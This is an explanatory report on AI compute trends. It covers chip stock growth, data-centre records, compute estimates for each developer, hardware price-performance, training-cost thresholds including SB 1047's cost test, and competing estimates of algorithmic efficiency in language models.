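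### How a stock responds to a surge in sales

Suppose an industry starts from nothing and sells 1 unit of computing power in its first year. Sales grow sixfold in the second year and 2.5-fold in each year after that, and no chips break.

| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Stock at end of year | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5 | 22 | 3.1 |
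| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5 | 59.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 93.75 | 2.5 | 153.25 | 2.6 |

From the third year on, sales grow at a constant rate, but growth in the stock keeps slowing because the stock is still adjusting to the earlier surge in sales. Someone who looked only at the stock might wrongly conclude that sales growth was slowing too.

Chip sales surged in 2023, but in Epoch AI's older series the stock of working Nvidia chips grew only 1.7 times that year, because there were already many older chips and many of the new H100s were not yet installed. The stock grew 2.7 times in 2024, when sales growth had already slowed.

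The same arithmetic gives a rough projection for 2026. The world's AI companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them that year. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times as high, they would add about 33 million and bring the total to about 53 million, 2.7 times the total a year earlier.

### Capacity for running agents

In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, such as writing and testing a program. The 4.6 figure combines chip sales with Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index instead of relying on peak speed alone. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times (4.6 ÷ 2.6) as much agentic work as a year earlier.

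H100-equivalents measure peak speed and leave out memory and the speed of data transfer between chips, so they are a poor guide to how well chips run agents, which depend heavily on memory. At each step, an agent sends the model much the same text as before with a little added. The system can save time by keeping its earlier intermediate results, but these take up a lot of memory. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, the system also has to move these results quickly between chips, and long sessions can fill the fastest memory and force the system to use slower kinds.

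Another method is to count how many agents a system can run at once. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded coding-agent sessions on a system, adds more until the system responds too slowly, and reports the result as agents per megawatt. This test comes closer to what users get than a data sheet does, but the result also depends on the choice of tasks and speed targets.

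Neither approach measures capacity for training. A chip with more memory may serve many more agents without training a model much faster, so a forecast of training runs can't use the 4.6 figure in place of the 2.6 figure.

### The largest data centres

The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every 7 months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. The January 2026 rate for chip sales is the same by coincidence. The record was 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, at a Google site, and reached 760,000 in May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus. By November 2026 the largest known site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and had 1.5 million.

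Epoch AI usually estimates a site's electrical power from satellite images, permits and company statements, then calculates how much computing power the company's main chips could provide with that electricity. The growth trend comes from only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random errors in the data, most estimates of growth fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year.

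Epoch AI doesn't expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would bring the size of the largest site back to its trend.

The record for power has grown more slowly, doubling every 10 months since mid-2024, or growing about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The gap between the two rates suggests that the largest sites get about 40% more computing out of each watt every year. This comparison is rough because the site with the most computing capacity doesn't always use the most power.

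A site's capacity only roughly indicates the size of the training runs there, partly because several companies can share a site, as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading AI developers used at the end of 2025. The estimates cover chips that the developers rent as well as chips that they or their parent companies own.

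| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million. That is 38% of the world's working AI chips if chips take three months to install, and about half if they take six. The rest serve other cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems such as those that choose ads and posts for Facebook and Instagram. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, and outsiders don't know exactly how the companies divide them, so the intervals for these two labs are wide.

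The estimate for OpenAI is based on the company's own figures for its electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into chips by assuming that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling shortly before. A megawatt can run about 690 H100s, or Blackwell chips with the computing capacity of about 1,210 H100s. As a result, while OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year, its estimated computing capacity grew about fourfold, from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.74 million in 2025.

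Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from the company's spending on cloud computing. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate from power, but 506,000 for the end of 2024. That would mean OpenAI's compute grew 3.2-fold in 2025 rather than 4.5-fold. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more because OpenAI disclosed them directly.

Anthropic's compute may have grown even faster in 2025, from about 209,000 H100-equivalents to 1.19 million. The growth rate is uncertain because the first number comes from Anthropic's reported spending and the second mainly from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, sent to investors. More recent spending figures also show Anthropic growing faster, with Epoch AI estimating in November 2026 that compute spending was growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI.

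### How total supply limits training runs

A developer uses only a small part of its compute to train its largest model. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's compute went to inference, and experiments usually use more of a developer's research compute than final training runs. So a company's installed compute can grow fourfold without changing the size of its largest run, or the run can grow while the number of chips stays the same.

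However, the number of chips sets an upper limit on the size of a training run. This table shows how much compute each of three groups of chips could supply in 90 days if the whole group worked on one run, using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. The last column compares the result with Grok 4, the largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
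|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 9 × 10^27 | 18 |
| All of OpenAI's, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.1 × 10^28 | 21 |
| All working AI chips, end of 2025 | 16 million | 1 × 10^29 | 200 |

No developer could do this. OpenAI would have to shut down ChatGPT for three months, and nobody could coordinate all the world's chips on one run. But training compute can still grow faster than the stock of chips because, as the table shows, even the largest known run needed only a tiny share of the world's chip capacity.

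Developers can't increase their share of the world's AI compute indefinitely. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20%, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than the world total. They could still make their largest training runs bigger for a while by diverting chips from inference and experiments, but inference brings in the revenue that pays for the chips.

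The alternative is to build chips faster, which would be extremely expensive. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. For frontier developers' compute to keep growing fourfold a year once they used most of the world's supply, that spending would have to more than double every year, even as computing got cheaper. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year. Epoch AI thinks faster growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. Even without that acceleration, it doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly, because constant spending would still add to the stock of chips for years.

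## Hardware price-performance, estimated from prices and specifications

Epoch AI currently estimates that price-performance (chip performance per dollar) grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, up from its earlier estimate of 1.37. The two estimates use different methods, and much of the gap between them may be due to timing.

### Averaging over chip models or over dollars

The older method treats each chip model as one data point. Researchers take its peak speed from the data sheet and its release price from sources such as news coverage and price archives, as Epoch AI does for its hardware database. They divide speed by price, usually after adjusting the price for inflation, and fit a line to the logarithm of the result against the release date.

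Epoch AI applied this to 470 graphics chips (GPUs) from 2006 to 2021, and later, in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), to a smaller set of machine-learning chips. The growth rate depends on which chips are on the list:

| Chips | Number of models | Number format | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 | 470 | 32-bit | 2.46 years | 1.33 |
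| GPUs with a known 16-bit speed | 91 | 16-bit | 2.30 years | 1.35 |
| GPUs used in machine learning | 26 | 32-bit | 2.07 years | 1.40 |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 32-bit | 2.95 years | 1.26 |
| Machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 | 33 | 32-bit | 2.1 years | 1.39 |

Epoch AI trusted the estimate in the first row most. It suspected that machine-learning GPUs seemed to improve faster partly because laboratories had started buying better ones. That group has only 26 models, so its 95% interval is wide, running from 1.54 to 3.13 years, and includes the estimates in all the other rows.

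For leading data-centre hardware, Epoch AI divided the price of a DGX, Nvidia's eight-GPU server, by eight, so each chip's price included a share of the server and its internal connections. When Epoch AI launched its hardware database, it estimated that the price-performance of leading chips improved by 30% a year. Its later headline rate was 37% a year.

A line through chip models gives a chip that hardly anyone bought the same weight as the H100. The newer method, behind the 1.49 figure, weights chips by sales:

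performance per dollar = sum of (speed × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Epoch AI calculates hardware price-performance for each quarter from 2023 to 2025, using 24 chips and measuring speed in bit-operations per second. Growth is 1.49 times a year in constant 2025 dollars, or 1.45 times in current dollars. The averages below are derived from Epoch AI's figures for each chip and are relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000.

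| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only about 6% a year, and in 2023 it fell for a while. Buyers were rushing to get H100s, which scored about 0.8 at their 2023 price of $30,000, and the share of spending on better-value chips, such as Google's TPUs, shrank. Then Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived, with scores of about 1.75 for the GB200 and 2.3 for the GB300, and average performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year.

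A dollar bought 2.5 times as much computing performance at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023, eleven quarters earlier. That is an increase by a factor of 1.40 a year, barely above the earlier rate of 1.37. The fitted line is steeper because nearly all of the gain came in the second half of the period. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66 doesn't resolve this sensitivity to timing, because the data contain only one big jump and nobody knows how often to expect another.

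A comparison over a longer period gives some support to the higher rate. In constant dollars, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. That is an increase of just under 1.5 times a year over a little more than nine years.

### Number format and sparsity

The chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses 32-bit speed, which makes old and new chips easy to compare but leaves out the formats that developers now train in. Epoch AI found that machine-learning chips are, on average, about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones when they use tensor cores (circuits built for multiplying matrices). With 8-bit integers they are about 13 times as fast. For the H100, the figures are about 15 and 30.

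The number format can change which chip is the best value. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the most 32-bit performance per dollar. With 4-bit integers, Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as much performance per dollar.

A switch to a number format with fewer bits happens once, but it raises the average growth rate of any period that includes it. Suppose bit-operations per dollar grow by a factor of 1.49 a year and a developer moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training during a three-year period. The switch doubles the number of operations per dollar, which multiplies annual growth by 1.26 over the three years, so operations per dollar grow by a factor of 1.88 a year. Compute thresholds are set in operations regardless of format, so the cost of reaching one falls at the 1.88 rate.

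Switches to new number formats are slow. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) estimates that 8-bit training could become standard by around 2028. Training with 4-bit numbers may follow, but it is still hard to keep stable. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes an 8-fold gain in training runs over the past ten years to lower-precision formats, or a factor of about 1.23 per year.

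Counting bit-operations doesn't completely remove the effect of number formats either. A B300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, which would make it about 130 times as fast as a P100 in bit-operations. Epoch AI's figure of 200 for the GB300, a product of the same generation, therefore seems to be based on its 4-bit speed, which is about three times its 8-bit speed. If so, a developer who trains in 8 bits gets only about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar from a GB300 as from an H100, instead of 2.3 times.

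Sparsity can also distort comparisons between chips. Since the A100, Nvidia's data sheets have often listed the speed a chip reaches by skipping zeros, which is double its dense speed but requires two of every four parameters to be zero. Anyone who compares a dense figure for an older chip with a sparse figure for a newer one will count a twofold gain that most developers won't get.

### Purchase price, rental price and achieved speed

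A chip's price depends on who is buying. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates what large companies spent on servers in 2024 for each H100-equivalent they gained. Microsoft, which bought almost entirely from Nvidia, paid about $39,000, and Google, which designs its own chips, paid $22,000. In its average, Epoch AI also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturers. An outside customer would probably pay more. If Google's share of purchases rises, the average improves even if no chip gets better or cheaper.

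Rental prices include electricity, buildings and the cloud company's profit, and they change with supply and demand. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, a new H100 cost about $31,000 in August 2026, while one cloud company rented them from $1.99 an hour. At that rate, the rent reaches the purchase price after 21 months of continuous use. IntuitionLabs warns that comparisons mislead when they mix advertised rates, spot prices and long-term contracts. When Epoch AI had no purchase price for a chip in its 2023 study, it used Google Cloud's rental price and assumed a profit margin of 40%.

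These estimates all use peak speed, so they miss any change in utilisation. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that memory capacity and memory speed doubled only about every four years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, so chips may spend more time waiting for data. If utilisation fell from 40% to 30% over three years, growth of 1.49 times a year in peak terms would be 1.35 times a year in practice.

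### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Nvidia often describes much faster progress. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by the company's chief scientist, presented a 1,000-fold increase in the speed of a single chip in ten years, from 3.94 trillion operations a second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. But the K20X figure is for 32-bit arithmetic, while the H100 figure is for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity.

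Dally divided the gain into four factors that multiply to 1,000: about 16 from smaller number formats, 12.5 from more complex instructions, 2.5 from better manufacturing and 2 from sparsity. Number formats account for 40% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Going from 32 bits to 8 gives more than a fourfold gain because multiplier circuits shrink much faster than the number of bits. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2. Complex instructions help because they do more arithmetic for the roughly 30 picojoules a chip uses to fetch and decode any instruction. That overhead is 20 times the energy of a single multiply-and-add, but only about a fifth of the energy of an instruction that multiplies two small matrices.

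Dividing out the factors brings the gain much closer to the other estimates:

| What counts | Gain in ten years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| Everything except sparsity | 500 | 1.9 |
| Everything except smaller formats | 63 | 1.5 |
| Only complex instructions and manufacturing | 31 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary 32-bit speed of the same two chips | 17 | 1.3 |

The last row uses the 32-bit speeds that Epoch AI lists for the K20X and the H100. The H100 figure excludes its tensor cores, so the row understates progress for AI.

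In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, Merritt connects the claim with "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive. Huang's own version was a 25-fold improvement every five years, or 1.9-fold a year. That rate measures speed per chip and excludes price, and newer chips cost far more.

A second gain claimed by Nvidia is much smaller after adjusting for price. In June 2024, Huang presented a gain in chip speed of about 1,000 times in eight years, from the P100 to Blackwell. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) calculated it as 1,053 times, or 263 without the change from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. Meanwhile, the price of a chip rose about 7.5-fold, from around $5,000 to between $35,000 and $40,000. A dollar therefore bought 140 times as much speed by Nvidia's count, or 35 times as much without the change of number format.

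Even 35-fold is probably too high for training. In Epoch AI's list, the B100, the first Blackwell chip, has a dense 16-bit speed only about 90 times that of the P100. Nvidia may have counted sparse operations, which would explain a factor of two, and used a faster version of the chip. With a 90-fold gain in speed, performance per dollar rose 12-fold in eight years, or 1.36 times a year.

### Multiplying cost by price-performance

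A training run's compute equals the money spent on it multiplied by the operations each dollar buys, so multiplying the growth rates of those two should give the growth rate of compute. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly growth in operations per dollar gives 5.2, close to the 5-fold yearly growth in training compute.

The match is less close than it appears, because growth in training compute is measured since 2020 and price-performance since 2023, and the cost trend depends heavily on the years and models chosen. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Multiplying 2.4 by the older price-performance rate of 1.37 implies compute growth of only 3.3 times a year. Poleg charts the cost of the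 most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 it was roughly ten times what GPT-4 had cost in 2023, which is growth of about 2 times a year.

The costs also cover different things from the chip prices. Fattorini and colleagues spread the price of the hardware over its useful life, charge each run for the time it uses and add energy. Using cloud rental prices instead, they estimate that costs grow 2.5 times a year. In Epoch AI's data, chips make up only about half of the cost, and other hardware and energy make up the rest. A run may also use chips bought a year or two earlier, at the price-performance of that time.

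The check is also not fully independent. Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so researchers calculate it from the hardware, the length of the run and the price of chips. The hardware and the length of the run also go into many estimates of training compute. The check can therefore expose a large error in one of the three rates, but it can't confirm that they are accurate.

### What it costs to reach a threshold

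Clark estimated in March 2024 that a training run would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $69 million for 10^26, not counting bugs and hardware failures. Multiplying both figures by 1.5 to allow for these gave him $10.4 million and $104 million. The cost also depends heavily on the hardware. With older A100s, 16-bit numbers, 60% utilisation and a price of $0.80 an hour, he got $119 million for 10^26 operations, before any allowance for failures.

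Price-performance trends then give a rough idea of how the $104 million changes:

| Growth in performance per dollar | March 2024 | March 2025 | March 2026 | March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 a year, as in the flat stretch | $104 million | $98 million | $93 million | $87 million |
| 1.37 a year | $104 million | $76 million | $55 million | $40 million |
| 1.49 a year | $104 million | $70 million | $47 million | $31 million |

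At the current rate, the cost of a $100 million run would fall to about $30 million in three years. Reaching the European threshold would cost a tenth of that, about $3 million, in March 2027.

A developer gets these savings only by moving to better chips. Clark assumed $2 an hour for an H100, and the cheapest rate IntuitionLabs quotes for 2026 is almost the same. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million for 5 × 10^26 operations, or $98 million per 10^26. That is more than Clark's $69 million, even though xAI released the model 16 months after his calculation. The price per chip-hour was nearly the same in both cases, but Clark assumed that each H100 would do about 40% more operations per second.

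### The cost test in SB 1047

California's legislators tried to deal with falling prices in SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill, titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

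By Clark's estimate, the two conditions were nearly equivalent in 2024. The compute condition alone would have covered smaller and smaller developers as chips improved, including some that could spend $30 million but not $100 million. The cost condition served an aim stated in the bill's findings, that the state should keep innovation and access to compute open to academic researchers and startups as well as large companies. If performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, $100 million buys about 3.2 × 10^26 operations in March 2027, so the compute needed for coverage would have more than tripled without new legislation. It would still have risen more slowly than frontier training compute, because developers were also increasing their budgets.

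But the cost condition would have made coverage less predictable. Developers were to make their own reasonable assessment of the cost, and Clark's two estimates for 10^26 operations, $69 million and $119 million before accounting for failures, fall below and above the cost threshold. From 2026, the threshold would also have risen with California's consumer price index, which has little to do with the price of computing.

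For fine-tuned versions of covered models, the bill set lower limits of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. At Clark's H100 price, that many operations cost about $21 million in 2024, so the compute limit was initially stricter. With performance per dollar growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, the cost would have fallen below $10 million in less than two years, making the dollar limit stricter. From 2027, a state agency could have changed both compute limits by regulation, but not the dollar amounts.

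## Effective compute, estimated from benchmarks and experiments

Better chips let a developer buy more operations for each dollar, and better methods and data let it get more out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency measures the second of these gains, and effective compute multiplies it by a model's training compute:

effective compute = training compute × g^(Y − Y0)

Here g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, Y is the year of training and Y0 is a reference year. If g is 3 and the reference year is 2023, a training run of 10^25 operations in 2026 has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^26, the number of operations a developer would have needed to get the same result with 2023 methods. Conversely, a developer in 2026 could match a 10^25 run from 2023 with 10^25 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 operations.

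Estimates of g can depend heavily on which test, score on that test and starting point researchers choose. For example, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 84% it halved every 5.4 months, and for 88% every 0.67 months, which would be a gain of about 250,000-fold in a year.

### A regression on language models

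The best-known figure for language models, about 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text. For about 231 of these models, they also had the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. They measured performance by loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token.

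They started from a scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers had fitted in 2022 to predict loss from a model's parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that each parameter and token becomes more effective every year, so they replaced N with N × e^(n(Y − Y0)) and D with D × e^(d(Y − Y0)). They chose the values of n and d that best explained why newer models had a lower loss than older models of the same size. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (n + d) years.

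The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to growth of 2.7 times per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rounds to 2 to 6. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten best together gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

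The estimate is uncertain partly because newer models usually had both better methods and more compute, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in a regression. The regression also treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected to this assumption, arguing that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, a lead author of the study, calls this objection potentially devastating. Ho also gives a wider interval for the study's estimate, 1.5 to 64 times a year, recalculated with newer data.

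The rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, and Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to greater scale. They also warn that they saw no gain close to 22,000-fold in their data. No language model trained by 2014 was large enough for a later one to match it with 22,000 times less compute.

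### Removing innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the estimated 22,000-fold growth in efficiency to specific inventions. They used ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure the effect. They trained small Transformers with older and newer versions of five components, including the optimizer (which adjusts the parameters) and the method of encoding each token's position. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same loss.

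Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. With all the improvements together, a modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, a design that many language models used before the Transformer. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied the 7.9 by published estimates for three things they had not tested: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, about 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers, which split text into tokens. The result was about 76, still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

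They found much of the missing gain by varying the size of the models. The reducible loss (the part above E) fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute. To match a Transformer's loss, an LSTM's compute therefore has to grow as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolate it to 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

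The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. DeepMind's 2022 study, known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced, showed that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion. Following the 2020 advice made little difference to small models but wasted more and more compute as models grew.

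At a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023, the reconstructed gain looks like this:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's advice | 352 |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Everything else | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

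Gundlach and colleagues conclude that their total falls short of the earlier study's by a factor of only 6.5 (22,000 ÷ 3,360), but theirs covers the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, while the earlier one covers nine. Over eleven years, a halving time of 8 months would give a gain of about 93,000-fold, or 28 times their total. The yearly rates are a fairer comparison, at 2.1-fold in the reconstruction and about 2.8-fold in the regression.

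The reconstruction also extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The 2023 budget is about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute range of the LSTM experiments. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anything from 485 to 35,860. More importantly, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in all these cases.

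### Estimates from capability indices

Loss on old collections of text is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or solve physics problems. Benchmarks test such abilities, but the best models soon get nearly everything right, so a single benchmark rarely covers more than a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method.

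To get from capability to efficiency, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit from extra compute and b the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family differ in size but share the same methods. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the central estimate is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

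Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The first two Llama families give rates of 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 result less but saw no strong reason to leave it out.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several levels on Artificial Analysis's index of model capability, the institute drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment was about 60-fold.

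These lines measure how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached, which is easier if the first model to reach it was trained inefficiently. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Epoch AI describes an extreme case in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

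### Data and model design

For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved results as much as 12 times more compute would, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to only 3.7 times more.

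Changing both together gave growth of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold in six years. That is much less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains (12 × 3.7), so these gains overlap too. Patel and Han expect their figure to be lower than others, partly because their models were too small to benefit from many innovations. Data quality could also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Data accounted for most of the gain in the experiment's small models, but the split may be different at the frontier.

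*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses statistics to separate progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular companies and models. Over the whole period studied, the shared progress was equivalent to 7.5 times more compute, or 11 times in an alternative version of the analysis, while the training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold. In the alternative version, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 186 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, even after accounting for date and developer. A model's year of release is therefore a poor guide to its effective compute.

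This table applies the yearly rates to the example of a 10^25 run:

| Estimate | Growth per year | Range | Operations needed to match a 10^25 run after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small experiments | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolation | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), regression | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), capability index | 6 | 1–50 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
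| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 | 2–50 | 1 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, forecast for the following year | 20 | 2–200 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| MIRI, weighted average for 2023–2025 | 60 | – | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The ranges aren't comparable, because Patel and Han's covers only one standard deviation of measurement error and Gundlach and colleagues' covers only the 25% change in the exponents. The last row is not a believable projection, since a single H100 using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation could perform 4.6 × 10^19 operations in about 16 hours. But people do use figures this high. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year when it argues that a compute threshold would have to come down over time.

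For years, Epoch AI used a single figure for the growth of software efficiency, about 3 times a year. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes models as becoming 3 times cheaper to develop each year, and its dashboard gave about the same rate in spring 2026. The dashboard's November 2026 version still lists software efficiency as a cause of AI progress but no longer gives a rate for it.

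### Whether a single multiplier exists

The formula for effective compute uses the same g for every model trained in a given year. If gains depend on scale, this is wrong, because the same invention might save a small developer half its compute and a large one 99%. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) estimates the difference using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. With training runs growing as they actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, almost entirely because of the switch to Transformers.

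A regression can show steady algorithmic progress in years when nobody invents anything. If all developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models, the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing, and the regression would have shown that growth as better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, argues on these grounds that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method.

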